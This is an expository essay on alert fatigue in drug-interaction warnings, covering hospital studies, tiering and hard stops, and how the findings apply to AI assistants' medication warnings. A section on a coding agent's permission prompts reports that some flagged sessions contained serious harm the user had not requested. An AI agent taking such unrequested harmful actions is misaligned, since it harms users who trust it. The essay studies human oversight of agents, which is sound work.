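Holbrook and colleagues' result may mean that interaction alerts do not work. Doctors and pharmacists may already catch the worst combinations, and alerts may mostly change prescriptions that would have done no harm. That would explain why prescribing changed but patients' health apparently did not.

The other reading is that the alerts were badly chosen or the trials too small to detect a benefit. Poor targeting makes a real benefit both smaller and harder to detect. Suppose a combination harms 1% of the patients who receive it and alerts prevent one case in seven, which is close to the pooled estimate. A trial would need about 74,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the alerts concerned only patients with a 10% risk, about 6,800 per group would be enough. Five of Holbrook and colleagues' eight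 studies randomized clusters, such as whole wards or practices, which generally increases the number needed.

Direct evidence of poor targeting comes from a hospital that changed its alert software. In an earlier study covering 2009 to 2011, when Wong and colleagues' hospital used its own carefully adjusted software, intensive-care clinicians overrode 56.3% of interaction alerts. The hospital then bought a commercial system and lost those adjustments. Alerts rose about fivefold, and clinicians overrode 91.9% of interaction alerts in the later study. The new system also showed alerts at a later stage of ordering, so targeting may not explain the whole increase. AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* describes a randomized trial in which patients received high-risk drug combinations 12% less often when alerts were restricted to those combinations.

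An alert's effect can also depend on who receives it. CTSA CCOS's *Can Digital Alerts Curb Antipsychotic Prescribing in Dementia Care?* reports a randomized trial with 146 clinicians in which an alert did not significantly reduce antipsychotic prescribing overall, but had more effect on clinicians who prescribed these drugs heavily. A result for one subgroup needs confirmation, but it makes sense that a warning would have the most effect on people whose habits it contradicts.

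Better prediction does not guarantee a benefit. *What MEnD-AKI Revealed About AI Alerts, With Sandra Kane-Gill, PharmD, MS* (Kane-Gill, 2026) describes a randomized trial across eight hospitals of a deep learning system that predicted acute kidney injury. Pharmacists reviewed the predictions and were supposed to phone physicians with urgent recommendations. Major kidney problems and deaths within 30 days were not significantly less common than with a passive alert. Staff could do nothing useful in response to more than half of the alerts, and only 12% of the high-priority recommendations reached physicians by phone. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if physicians promptly received advice they could use.

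On balance, the trials provide no good evidence that a typical interaction alert improves patients' health, but they are too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit from alerts aimed at the few patients in serious danger. Removing alerts indiscriminately could do harm. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Digital systems in general practice could reduce medication errors* mentions a case that NHS England described in January 2026, in which disabling a decision-support system may have contributed to a patient's death from a paracetamol overdose.

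## Why people respond less as alerts repeat

Doctors override most drug interaction alerts, and hospitals often blame alert fatigue. That fatigue could have several causes: too many alerts at once, a history of false alarms, a message that looks the same every time, or an interruption at a bad moment. Each needs a different remedy, so a designer who guesses the wrong cause may make a change that doesn't help.

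### Four possible causes

*Overload* means having more to read than time or attention allows. If overload is the cause, we would expect people to respond less to every alert, even a new and accurate one, when alerts arrive together or the work is complicated. Their response should recover on a quiet day.

*Learned distrust* comes from false alarms. People notice that an alert is usually wrong and stop acting on it. If this is why they respond less, their response rate should depend on the share of alerts that are right, regardless of the number of alerts, and should not recover after a week's holiday.

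*Habituation* is the weakening of a person's response to a repeated sight or sound, and it happens even when the alerts are accurate. The response should weaken with each exposure, recover partly after a break, and strengthen when the alert looks different.

*Bad timing* means that the alert competes with another task. If this is the cause, people should ignore even the first alert they see, and they should respond to the same alert more often if it appears a minute later.

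The user with the sore back may have stopped reading the last paragraph of each reply for any of these reasons. Tuesday's list was long and mostly irrelevant to them. The warnings always came in the same place, in much the same tone, and after the answer, when the user already had what they wanted.

### Volume and repeats in New York clinics

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tried to separate overload from desensitization, their term for a response that fades with repeated exposure. They used three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at primary care clinics in and around New York. These clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as notices that a patient was due for a vaccine, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician accepted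 about a fifth of the reminders. Acceptance of the drug alerts was below 1% and could hardly fall further, so the clearer results concern the reminders.

Clinicians with more patients or more appointments accepted reminders about as often as the others. But the likelihood of acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per appointment (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%). It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, meaning reminders the clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Repeats made up 26% of a typical clinician's reminders and 32% of the drug alerts.

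Part of the 30% may be arithmetic rather than fatigue. These clinicians typically received about three reminders per appointment. If a clinician receives a fourth, useless reminder and still accepts the same ones as before, the acceptance rate falls by 25% even though the clinician is paying just as much attention. A better sign of overload is whether people remember what they read. Ancker and colleagues cite Baseman and colleagues' trial of public health messages, in which each additional message per week lowered the odds of recalling a message's content by 41%.

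The result for repeats is also hard to interpret. Ancker and colleagues treat a repeat as a sign that the reminder contains little new information. However, a reminder that a clinician ignores will probably come back at the next visit, so ignoring reminders may cause repeats as well as result from them. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeats when they had overridden the reminder the first time, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. Many of those who overrode a reminder again presumably had a good reason the first time that still applied.

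The researchers looked for desensitization by following six newly introduced reminders. Desensitization should have made acceptance peak early and then decline, but this happened for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for older patients. Acceptance of that reminder probably declined because patients who came late in the season were more likely to have had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule out habituation. The clinics had also used the same record system since 2003, so a new reminder may have looked like an old one from its first day.

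Other studies did find a decline. Ancker and colleagues mention one by Embi and Leonard in which the response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* reports that overrides rose over 18 months at a large hospital, and rose most among doctors who received the most alerts. Those doctors also saw more false alarms and more repetition, so overload, distrust and habituation could each explain the rise. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, a review of 60 articles, found contradictory effects of alert frequency, and most of the factors with a measurable effect had been studied only once.

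### Matching the response to an alarm's record

The classic evidence for learned distrust is a laboratory experiment. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded at about the rate the alarms were true, a pattern psychologists call *probability matching*. The rest responded to all the alarms or none. Bliss's dissertation on the experiment, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993), reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task had only modest effects.

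Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25 of 100 alarms are true, a person who responds to 25 at random catches about six real dangers and misses about 19. Under the threshold formula for deciding when to warn, this person should respond to every alarm if the benefit of responding to a real one is more than three times the harm of a needless response, and to none otherwise.

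Matching would also make an oversensitive detector much worse. In the invented example of 100 people in danger, the stricter threshold warned 90 of them, and 8% of its warnings were right. The looser one warned 99, and 2% were right. If users heeded a random 8% of warnings under the stricter threshold and 2% under the looser one, about seven people would be protected in the first case and two in the second. Real users would probably do better, because the students' alarms were never this unreliable and users can judge a written warning by what it says.

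Hospital staff seem to learn distrust too. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, describes staff who ignored alarms after too many false or useless ones, and some who deliberately disabled them. Staff who distrust alerts completely may not feel fatigued by them. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". A hospital that only asked its staff whether alerts tired them could therefore get reassuring answers about a useless system.

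People who distrust a system can also respond more selectively than the students did. In *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2025) grouped 67 hospital studies by how long the software had been in use. Clinicians rarely questioned the accuracy of the data behind the software's advice until 7 to 12 months after it was introduced, when they understood the system better. After two to five years, they often described weighing the advice against their own judgement and rejecting what did not fit. After more than five years, they reported workarounds and alert fatigue, but also some relief where hospitals had modified the alerts.

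This suggests that people can learn from experience which advice to ignore, and that fatigue is partly reversible. But the pattern may not describe how any one clinician changed, because the review mostly compares different systems at different ages. Few of its 67 studies returned to the same system, and 28 took place within a system's first six months.

### The same warning every day

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed the same people over time. In the first experiment, 15 people looked at computer security warnings in a brain scanner on five consecutive days. As the warnings repeated, activity in visual areas of the brain fell and people's eyes settled on fewer points. Attention recovered only partly overnight.

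The second experiment measured what people did. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked phone apps from a store that, unknown to them, the researchers had built. Before each download, the store displayed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must refuse, such as deleting their photos or recording sound at any time. They saw about five of these displays a day, and roughly a third included a forbidden permission.

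Students whose warnings always looked the same refused 87% of the forbidden apps at the start and 55% after three weeks. Students whose warnings kept changing in appearance, sometimes with animation, went from refusing 87% to refusing 76%. Students also refused more often after a break of a day or more.

Overload is an unlikely explanation because five warnings a day is not many. Distrust may have contributed to the decline in both groups, since nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app, and some students probably got bored with the study. Habituation is the best explanation for the 21-point gap between the groups, because they differed only in how the warnings looked. It may not explain the 11-point decline that occurred even with changing warnings. The students still cared about the permissions afterwards, rating their concern about the forbidden ones at 6 out of 7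 on average. Three weeks is too short to show whether people eventually tune out changing warnings as well.

Dismissing an alert can also become a habit. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, studied 1,152 doctors at a Singapore hospital campus, starting when it introduced an alert about patients who had had a urinary catheter for a long time. The doctors dismissed 91% of 66,049 alerts. Average time per alert fell from 5.9 seconds at the first exposure to 2.4 at the sixtieth, and doctors dismissed 13% of alerts in under a second, which is hardly enough time to read one. Doctors were more likely to dismiss the alert the more often they had dismissed it before.

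Doctors need less time for an alert when they already know its text, so the faster handling does not prove carelessness. But the design made it easy to get into the habit of dismissing the alert. Dismissing it took one click, and it returned whenever a doctor opened the patient's record, until someone ordered the catheter's removal or gave a reason for keeping it. Each patient set off more than 30 alerts on average.

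### The wrong moment

The catheter alert also appeared just as a doctor opened a record, usually to do something else. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* typically said they dismissed such alerts quickly.

*More Harm Than Good?* (Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) measured the effect of timing alone. Working with Google engineers, the researchers showed 856 people a Chrome browser message offering to remove unwanted software. Each person saw it once, at one of nine moments during an online task about videos. When it appeared between activities, such as after a video or while a page was loading, 22% to 46% of people ignored it. When it appeared while they were typing, watching the video, copying a code or about to close the window, 74% to 87% ignored it.

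The experiment did not repeat the message, so repetition within it cannot explain this difference. Poor timing alone can make most people miss a message. The timing was easy to fix here because the message could be delayed by a minute, but a warning about tablets that someone is about to take often cannot be.

### Permission prompts in a coding agent

AI products now provide similar evidence. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run commands on a user's computer, and in manual mode it asks the user to approve them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so most of the approvals are probably right. However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

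Many users also stop prompts from appearing, much as the hospital staff disabled alarms. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any such command and another 43% have rules with much the same effect. It also reports that 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

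A high approval rate cannot show whether people would notice a dangerous command. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

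Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier, which can now review commands in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its success did not depend on session length. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only six that they had refused.

The blinding was necessary, since testers who knew the purpose would have examined every prompt. But the testers worked in a test environment without their own code or data at stake, and people may be more careful with their own projects. The decline from 17% to 5% is also hard to interpret. Each tester saw one planted command, so the figures compare different people at different points instead of tracking each person's attention over time. Anthropic does not report whether it chose those points at random.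 If it did not, the testers who had passed 50 prompts may simply have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the results when announcing that the classifier would become the default. It did not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this study, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones. These limitations probably don't overturn the main finding that most testers approved a command they should have refused.

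Data from real use are consistent with this. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence about attention because the comparison was not randomized and a model graded the harm.

### Which causes fit the coding data

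The decline during a session fits habituation, since permission prompts look much alike. It also fits learned distrust, because a tester who reaches the fiftieth prompt has probably seen dozens of harmless commands. Tiredness could also cause it.

None of these explains why about 83% of testers missed the dangerous command even early in a session, unless earlier work had already given them the habit of approving prompts. Some may not have recognized the danger. Others were probably concentrating on the coding task, and people whom Jenkins and colleagues interrupted mid-task ignored a new message about as often. Repetition seems to have raised a miss rate that was already high.

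Timing could explain the contrast between plans and prompts, but so could habituation and learned distrust. A plan usually arrives at a natural pause, before the work begins, whereas a permission prompt interrupts it. Plans are also less frequent and more varied, so habituation predicts the same contrast. Learned distrust predicts it too, though in this case people learn to pay attention. They have good reason to read plans, which need correcting far more often than routine commands do, since a user may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. The 39% therefore partly measures how often users want something different.

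The contrast is evidence against the idea that people approve prompts because they refuse to read. Users often find something to change in a plan, even though plans generally take longer to read than commands. People may give more thought to one decision about a whole piece of work than to 50 decisions about its parts. Similarly, they could give more thought to an assistant's single warning about three medicines taken together than to a separate warning about each.

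### Matching the remedy to the cause

The remedy for overload is to show fewer alerts at a time. Ancker and colleagues suggest first cutting repeated alerts for the same patient. An assistant could likewise avoid repeating a warning the user has already answered, unless something relevant has changed, such as the user starting a new drug or vomiting overnight.

When people ignore alerts because they distrust them, the alerts need to be more accurate. Changing their appearance will not help for long if they are usually wrong. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant alerts. Trust may have grown even less than this modest drop suggests, because removing alerts that everyone overrides lowers the rate even if people respond to the remaining alerts as before. Trust may also return slowly, since people who no longer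 read the warnings won't notice that they have improved.

Breaks and variation help counter habituation. An assistant can easily change a warning's wording and position, but it should save these changes for warnings that deserve attention. If a useless warning had a striking new design, people would read it and then learn to distrust that design too.

An alert that would come at a bad time should wait for a pause, if the danger allows it. In a chat, the user has usually just asked a question and is waiting for the reply, so the start of the reply is probably a good time. On Thursday, the assistant should put the advice about all three medicines before the answer about ibuprofen, where the user is most likely to read it.

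If designers don't know which cause matters most, they should start by removing needless alerts. This reduces the number of alerts, raises the share that are accurate and exposes people to less repetition. It doesn't help when an accurate warning arrives while the user is busy, so designers need to address timing separately.

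## Ranking alerts by severity and limiting interruptions

After a hospital removes its needless alerts, the remaining ones still warn of anything from drug combinations that can kill to those that call for an extra blood test. *Tiering* means sorting alerts by severity and presenting each level differently. Typically, the few worst combinations get a hard stop, serious ones get an interruptive alert, and the others get a passive alert. The aim is to interrupt people only when it matters, so someone has to rank the dangers correctly.

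### How a panel assigns a tier

Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues (2013) reviewed 20 years of research for *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* and discussed it with a panel of 15 people from hospitals, knowledge-base companies and drug regulators. The panel chose five criteria for ranking an interaction: its severity, its probability, what clinicians can do about it, the patient's characteristics, and the quality of the evidence.

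Severity covers the chance of death or injury. The panel thought the probability of harm mattered just as much, and that probability can be very low if staff take simple precautions. For example, certain minerals stop patients from absorbing quinolone antibiotics properly, but a nurse can prevent this by giving the two at different times.

The evidence for ranking drug interactions by severity is often poor. Researchers have tested few interactions in randomized trials, so knowledge-base companies rely heavily on manufacturers' product labels. The companies described these labels as inaccurate, out of date and inconsistent between countries.

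A panel also has to judge whether a doctor could ever be right to prescribe both drugs. Amiodarone, a heart drug, slows the breakdown of the antipsychotic aripiprazole. A doctor can choose a different heart drug, halve the aripiprazole dose, or watch the patient for shaking, vomiting and confusion. The combination is manageable, so a hard stop would be a mistake.

One panellist argued that an interaction should rank higher if the doctor can easily use another drug, because there is then less reason to accept the risk. The panel thought that options such as monitoring belonged in the text of the alert and should not affect the ranking. The panellist's argument seems better for deciding when to interrupt someone, because a warning does more good when the doctor has an easy alternative, and the threshold formula gives more value to warnings that do more good.

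Companies usually cannot apply the criterion about the patient, because they rank interactions without seeing any patient's record. A tier therefore describes a typical case and may be wrong for a particular patient.

### Three tiers in Boston clinics

Partners HealthCare, a group of hospitals and clinics in Boston, introduced three tiers in 2001, and a committee assigned each interaction to one of them. Paterno (2006), in *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level*, describes how they worked:

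- Level 1 was a hard stop for the very few combinations that no patient should take, such as sildenafil (Viagra) with a nitrate for angina. The button for continuing with the order stayed inactive until the clinician agreed to stop the older drug.
- Level 2 interrupted the clinician, who could keep both drugs after giving a reason.
- Level 3 was a short note on the prescribing screen that needed no response.

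Shah and colleagues (2006) studied selective alerts of this kind in 31 practices over six months. The alerts covered drug interactions and other hazards, such as drugs unsuitable in pregnancy. Of 18,115 alerts, 71% were passive. Clinicians accepted 67% of the 5,182 that interrupted them, far more than the roughly one in five that is typical for interaction alerts. Many of the overrides also sound reasonable. *Computerized prescribing alerts can be designed to be widely accepted*, a summary of the study, lists clinicians' reasons, including moving the patient from one drug to the other (42%) and long-term use of the combination (21%). But the study had no comparison group of practices without tiers, so the high acceptance may reflect the choice of alerts, the clinicians or the tiers.

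Interaction alerts on their own did less well. Paterno examined a year of these alerts, starting in February 2004, also from 31 practices. Of 16,603 alerts, 73 were Level 1, 3,770 were Level 2 and 12,760 were Level 3. Level 3 alerts didn't require a response, so tiering spared clinicians 77% of the potential interruptions. Clinicians accepted 46% of the Level 2 alerts.

Acceptance rates within the tier varied widely around that average. Clinicians accepted 59 of 65 alerts about combining two very similar migraine drugs, but only 18 of 64 about combining tacrolimus, which prevents transplant rejection, with the antifungal drug voriconazole. Clinicians can easily drop a second migraine drug, but a transplant patient with a fungal infection may need both medicines. A committee could use such figures to find alerts that belong in another tier, if it also checks whether the overrides were justified.

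Paterno did not measure whether the Level 3 notes changed prescribing. Some were almost certainly useless, including 123 about a cholesterol drug and an antifungal shampoo. These did little damage as passive notes, but they would have given clinicians more reason to distrust the system if they had interrupted their work.

Lisinopril with certain diuretics was also Level 3. That is sensible for the pair alone, since doctors often prescribe such drugs together. However, the tier does not rise when the patient adds ibuprofen.

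### One knowledge base, two displays

Unlike the study of the clinics, *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared tiered alerts with untiered ones. It used a year of alerts from two Partners hospitals that shared the same knowledge base. Massachusetts General displayed the alerts in tiers. At Brigham and Women's Hospital, every alert interrupted the clinician, who could override any of them by typing a reason.

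| | Tiered display | Untiered display |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | 31,876 | 39,474 |
| Most severe alerts accepted | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe alerts accepted | 29% | 10% |
| Overall acceptance | 29% | 10% |

The software gave clinicians no choice, so the 100% does not measure whether they agreed with the alerts. The 34% is more informative because clinicians could proceed when there was no hard stop, and they went ahead with about two-thirds of the combinations that the committee thought nobody should prescribe.

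The moderately severe alerts allow a fairer comparison, since clinicians at both hospitals could override them. Clinicians at the tiered hospital accepted almost three times as many. A slide on the results, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, suggests they had less alert fatigue because fewer alerts interrupted them.

That is plausible, but the study was not randomized. Each hospital had its own ordering system, doctors, patients and habits, and any of these could have affected acceptance. The large number of alerts makes the percentages precise, but the comparison is still between one hospital and another. One difference probably worked against the tiered display by making alerts easier to override. Clinicians at the Brigham had to type a reason for an override, while the tiered version that Paterno describes also let users pick one from a list.

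The Brigham later adopted tiers itself. Cornu, Phansalkar and colleagues (2018), in *High-priority and low-priority drug-drug interactions*, analysed its alerts from 2012 for interactions listed as especially important. Clinicians still overrode about three-quarters or more of the alerts that interrupted them and could be overridden. The list differs from the earlier set of alerts, so this is not a proper before-and-after comparison, but tiers evidently did not make most clinicians comply.

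### Removing the middle tier

Until January 2014, software at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore, interrupted clinicians for drug interactions rated severe or intermediate. The hospital then turned off the intermediate alerts, expecting to cut its interaction alerts by about three-quarters. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after it.

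After the change, the share of medication orders that set off any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Clinicians cancelled 7.4% of the orders with alerts, up from 5.3%. Acceptance of interaction alerts that appeared alone rose from 2.1% to 3.9%.

Removing intermediate alerts could explain that increase even if clinicians paid no more attention to severe ones. Clinicians accepted 398 of 19,217 interaction alerts (2.1%) before the change and 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) afterwards. The researchers could not separate severe from intermediate alerts in the earlier period. If clinicians had already been accepting about 175 of 4,461 severe alerts, they would have accepted 223 of the other 14,756, or 1.5%. Removing those other alerts would raise the overall acceptance rate to 3.9%.

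The hospital's other alerts are a better test of attention because their rules did not change. Acceptance of alerts about duplicate drugs stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. Both should have risen if fewer interaction alerts had reduced alert fatigue.

Removing more alerts might still have worked. After the change, 77% of the alerts that appeared alone were duplicate-drug alerts, which appeared whenever someone ordered a medicine that the patient had received in the past 24 hours. All the alerts also used the same box, typeface and colour, so a clinician who had learned to dismiss them was unlikely to notice that they had become slightly more useful.

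### Alerts only for high-risk combinations

The Dutch trial that found a 12% fall in high-risk drug combinations provides stronger evidence. Bakker and colleagues (2024) gave nine intensive-care units software that alerted doctors only to combinations considered high-risk in intensive care. The units switched to the software one after another in random order (a *stepped-wedge* design), so the researchers could compare patients treated before and after each switch while other units were still waiting.

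The 9,887 patients in the trial received an average of 26.2 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations with the new software and 35.6 without it, a raw difference of 26%. After the researchers accounted for differences between units and patients, the reduction was 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%), or about four fewer high-risk combinations per 1,000 administrations.

The result shows that well-chosen alerts can change which drugs patients receive. It is less clear how much of the benefit came from leaving out the other alerts. Five of the units already had interaction alerts, so their doctors switched from a broader set to a selective one. The other four had none, and their doctors might have responded to any reasonable set of alerts. Bell and colleagues also say the trial shortened stays in intensive care, though its main outcome was which drugs patients received rather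 than whether they were harmed.

### Blocking the order

The antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole strengthens the effect of the blood thinner warfarin, and taking both can cause serious bleeding. Strom and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia to either a "nearly hard stop" alert for this combination or standard practice. Clinicians who saw the alert and still wanted to prescribe both drugs had to take extra steps, usually calling the pharmacy.

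The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57%) in the hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (14%) in the control group.

The university's review board ended the trial after about six months because four patients who needed immediate treatment got it late. Two were waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. None of them was harmed, according to Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals.

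Four delays are a lot for 194 alerts. At the control group's rate, clinicians would have abandoned about 26 of those orders instead of 111. The hard stop therefore caused roughly one delay for every 21 additional orders abandoned. The hard stop could still be worthwhile if it prevented several serious bleeds, but the reported results do not show how many it prevented. An abandoned order also counts as a success whether the clinician avoided a dangerous combination or gave up on a necessary antibiotic.

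The Boston clinics put the same two drugs in Level 2, where clinicians could override the alerts. They accepted 110 of 260 (42%). The two studies' figures are not directly comparable, because clinic patients are usually less ill than hospital patients and the studies defined success differently. Still, an ordinary interruption may achieve much of what a hard stop does, with less risk of delay. Paterno also points out that doctors can use this combination judiciously, which makes it a poor candidate for a hard stop.

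A hard stop is easier to defend for sildenafil with nitrates, because nobody is likely to have a good reason to continue. An AI assistant should apply a similar standard before refusing to discuss a combination of medicines, because some people who ask will have a doctor's instructions to take both.

### Alerts that need no response

Level 3 notes are at the other end of the scale, and the main concern is that they may go unread. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (2010) compared two alerts about combining warfarin with NSAIDs such as ibuprofen, which can also cause bleeding. One group of clinicians saw a commercial passive alert, and the other saw a customized alert that required a response. Clinicians did not reorder the drug after 154 of 560 passive alerts (28%) and 114 of 464 customized ones (25%).

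Requiring a response therefore brought no detectable improvement, but the odds of inappropriate ordering with the customized alert could have been anywhere from 31% lower to 116% higher. The trial also had no group without alerts, so the clinicians might have dropped the same orders anyway.

Compared with the result for the hard stop, this suggests that making people click is not enough to change behaviour. The hard stop made it troublesome to go ahead, which may be why it worked so well and is probably also why it delayed treatment. However, the two trials involved different drugs, and clinicians may have had better alternatives to the antibiotic than to the painkiller.

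According to *Computerized clinical decision support systems for drug prescribing and management*, unobtrusive reminders also failed in a trial by Palen and colleagues (2006) involving 207 primary care physicians and 26,586 patients. Physicians who received the reminders did not order the recommended laboratory tests more often for patients on particular drugs.

Bell and colleagues' review looks more favourable to passive alerts, since all four studies that used only passive alerts reported better prescribing, but none of the four was randomized. A passive tier can still be useful for information that a doctor may want to look up, but a designer should not rely on it to prevent serious harm.

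### Disagreement about what is severe

The tiers vary greatly from one institution to another. Cornu and colleagues checked five record systems in four countries for alerts on 15 types of interaction that experts in an earlier project had said every system should treat as highly severe. Both US systems, which belonged to Partners, had alerts for all 15. The British and Korean systems had alerts for 11, and the Belgian system had alerts for nine.

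The differences are larger for individual pairs of drugs. In the table, the US column is for the Brigham.

| Combination | Belgium | US | UK | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifampin (for tuberculosis) and atazanavir (for HIV) | Contraindicated | Passive note | Password needed to override | Not listed |
| Amiodarone (for heart rhythm) and chloroquine (for malaria) | Precautionary monitoring | Interruptive alert | Hard stop | Not listed |
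| Simvastatin (for cholesterol) and ritonavir (for HIV) | Monitoring or adjustment | Hard stop | Hard stop | Interruptive alert |

Some of this may reflect local practice, such as how easily a hospital can monitor patients. But rankings also change within one institution. Between 2009 and 2011, the Boston clinics moved the combination of simvastatin and the antifungal ketoconazole from a passive note to an interruptive alert and then to a hard stop.

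Published references disagree as well. The Boston committee put the combination of the painkiller tramadol and the muscle relaxant cyclobenzaprine in Level 2. One of the two references that Paterno consulted rated the interaction "major" because of a risk of seizures, and the other listed no interaction. Clinicians accepted 63% of the alerts. In 27 cases they overrode the alert and chose the reason "will adjust dose as recommended", although the alert recommended no dose.

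Experts agree more about which interactions are unimportant. Cornu and colleagues also looked for 33 interactions from an expert list of those too minor to justify an interruption. Only the US systems had alerts turned on for any of them, covering three types of interaction, and most of these alerts were passive. A hospital that wants fewer interruptions can therefore start by removing those for interactions that hardly anyone thinks justify them.

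Clinicians overrode between 57% and 83% of the interruptive alerts even for interactions on the high-priority list. In four of the five systems, most of the overridden alerts concerned statins, such as simvastatin, taken with drugs that slow their breakdown. As with the blood thinners in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, one badly targeted rule can fill the top tier with alerts that people learn to dismiss. Hospitals should therefore check which rules produce the most overrides before redesigning the whole scale.

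*Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, a comparison of three interaction databases, calls for a universal framework for rating severity and evidence. Shared definitions would at least show whether two hospitals disagree about the danger of an interaction or just use different terms for it. They would not settle cases where the evidence consists of a few reports and a product label.

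### The risk in switching alerts off

If experts disagree about how dangerous a combination is, a hospital that switches off its alert may be removing a useful warning. Bayview did not measure whether patients came to harm after it removed its middle tier. Its researchers acknowledge that they relied on a company's ratings and may have lost some important alerts while keeping some worthless ones. They also cite a study in which alerts limited to the drugs most clearly known to prolong the QT interval would have identified fewer than half of the patients at risk of torsades de pointes.

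A high override rate is not enough to justify removing an alert, because a doctor may override it and then monitor the patient more closely. A small review that finds no harm is not enough either. Wong and Wright (2017) report no injuries in 43 cases where clinicians overrode alerts about contraindicated combinations. With so few cases, the true injury rate could be as high as about 7%, which would be unacceptable if the injuries were serious.

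If clinicians rarely read passive alerts, moving a doubtful alert to the passive tier may have much the same effect on patients as switching it off. A hospital should therefore review the evidence as carefully before downgrading an alert as before removing one.

Improving the wording and layout of alerts carries less risk because it doesn't remove any warnings. *Barriers and Facilitators to Implementation of Medication Decision Support Systems* cites a review by Hussain and colleagues (2019), which concluded that interaction design (designing how people use the software) and tailoring alerts to clinical roles could reduce alert fatigue.

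Bayview's alerts appeared only when a clinician tried to sign all the orders from a session, well after choosing each drug. They gave only the categories of the two medicines, so the clinician had to open another screen to find out which drugs were involved and how serious the danger was. The Bayview researchers recommend showing the alert when the clinician first enters the drug, and stating which drugs interact, what harm they could cause, how serious it is and what to do. On Thursday, an assistant that followed this advice would name all three medicines, describe the danger to the kidneys and say whom to call, instead of warning only that some medicines may interact.

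## Choosing the assistant's response and who receives it

### How users differ from prescribers

A hospital alert goes to a professional who is deciding on someone else's care. A doctor who overrides a warning about ibuprofen can order a kidney test and check the result the next day. Most people who ask an AI assistant about ibuprofen have no medical training and cannot order a test. They also have less reason to think they know better than the warning, so clinicians' override rates of 80% or 90% are probably a poor guide to how often users would ignore good advice.

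The user is often the person in danger and occasionally the source of it. The designers of a drug interaction checker can assume that doctors want their patients to be safe, so they can show doctors everything the software finds. The designers of an assistant can't always assume that a user wants the person at risk to be safe.

Hospital software records overrides, but a user who dislikes an assistant's reply can reword the question, open a new chat or try another company's assistant. If the user says nothing after a warning, they may have followed it, rejected it or never read it. Developers therefore cannot calculate a reliable override rate from their logs.

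The assistant has a large advantage over an interaction checker because it writes the answer itself and can make it safer without issuing an alert. A checker can only comment on or block an order that a doctor has written. If the user with the sore back had mentioned the lisinopril and the diuretic before asking for a painkiller, the assistant could have suggested paracetamol, which would have made the user safer even without reading a warning.

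### Six possible responses

From least to most intrusive, an assistant that suspects a combined risk can:

1. adjust its answer silently, for example by suggesting paracetamol to someone whose other medicines make ibuprofen risky;
2. ask one question, such as whether the user takes any other medicines;
3. give one specific warning that names the danger and what to do about it;
4. withhold part of the answer, which OpenAI calls a *safe completion* if the rest of the answer still helps as far as is safe;
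5. refuse the request;
6. involve another person, such as a parent, a friend or a human reviewer.

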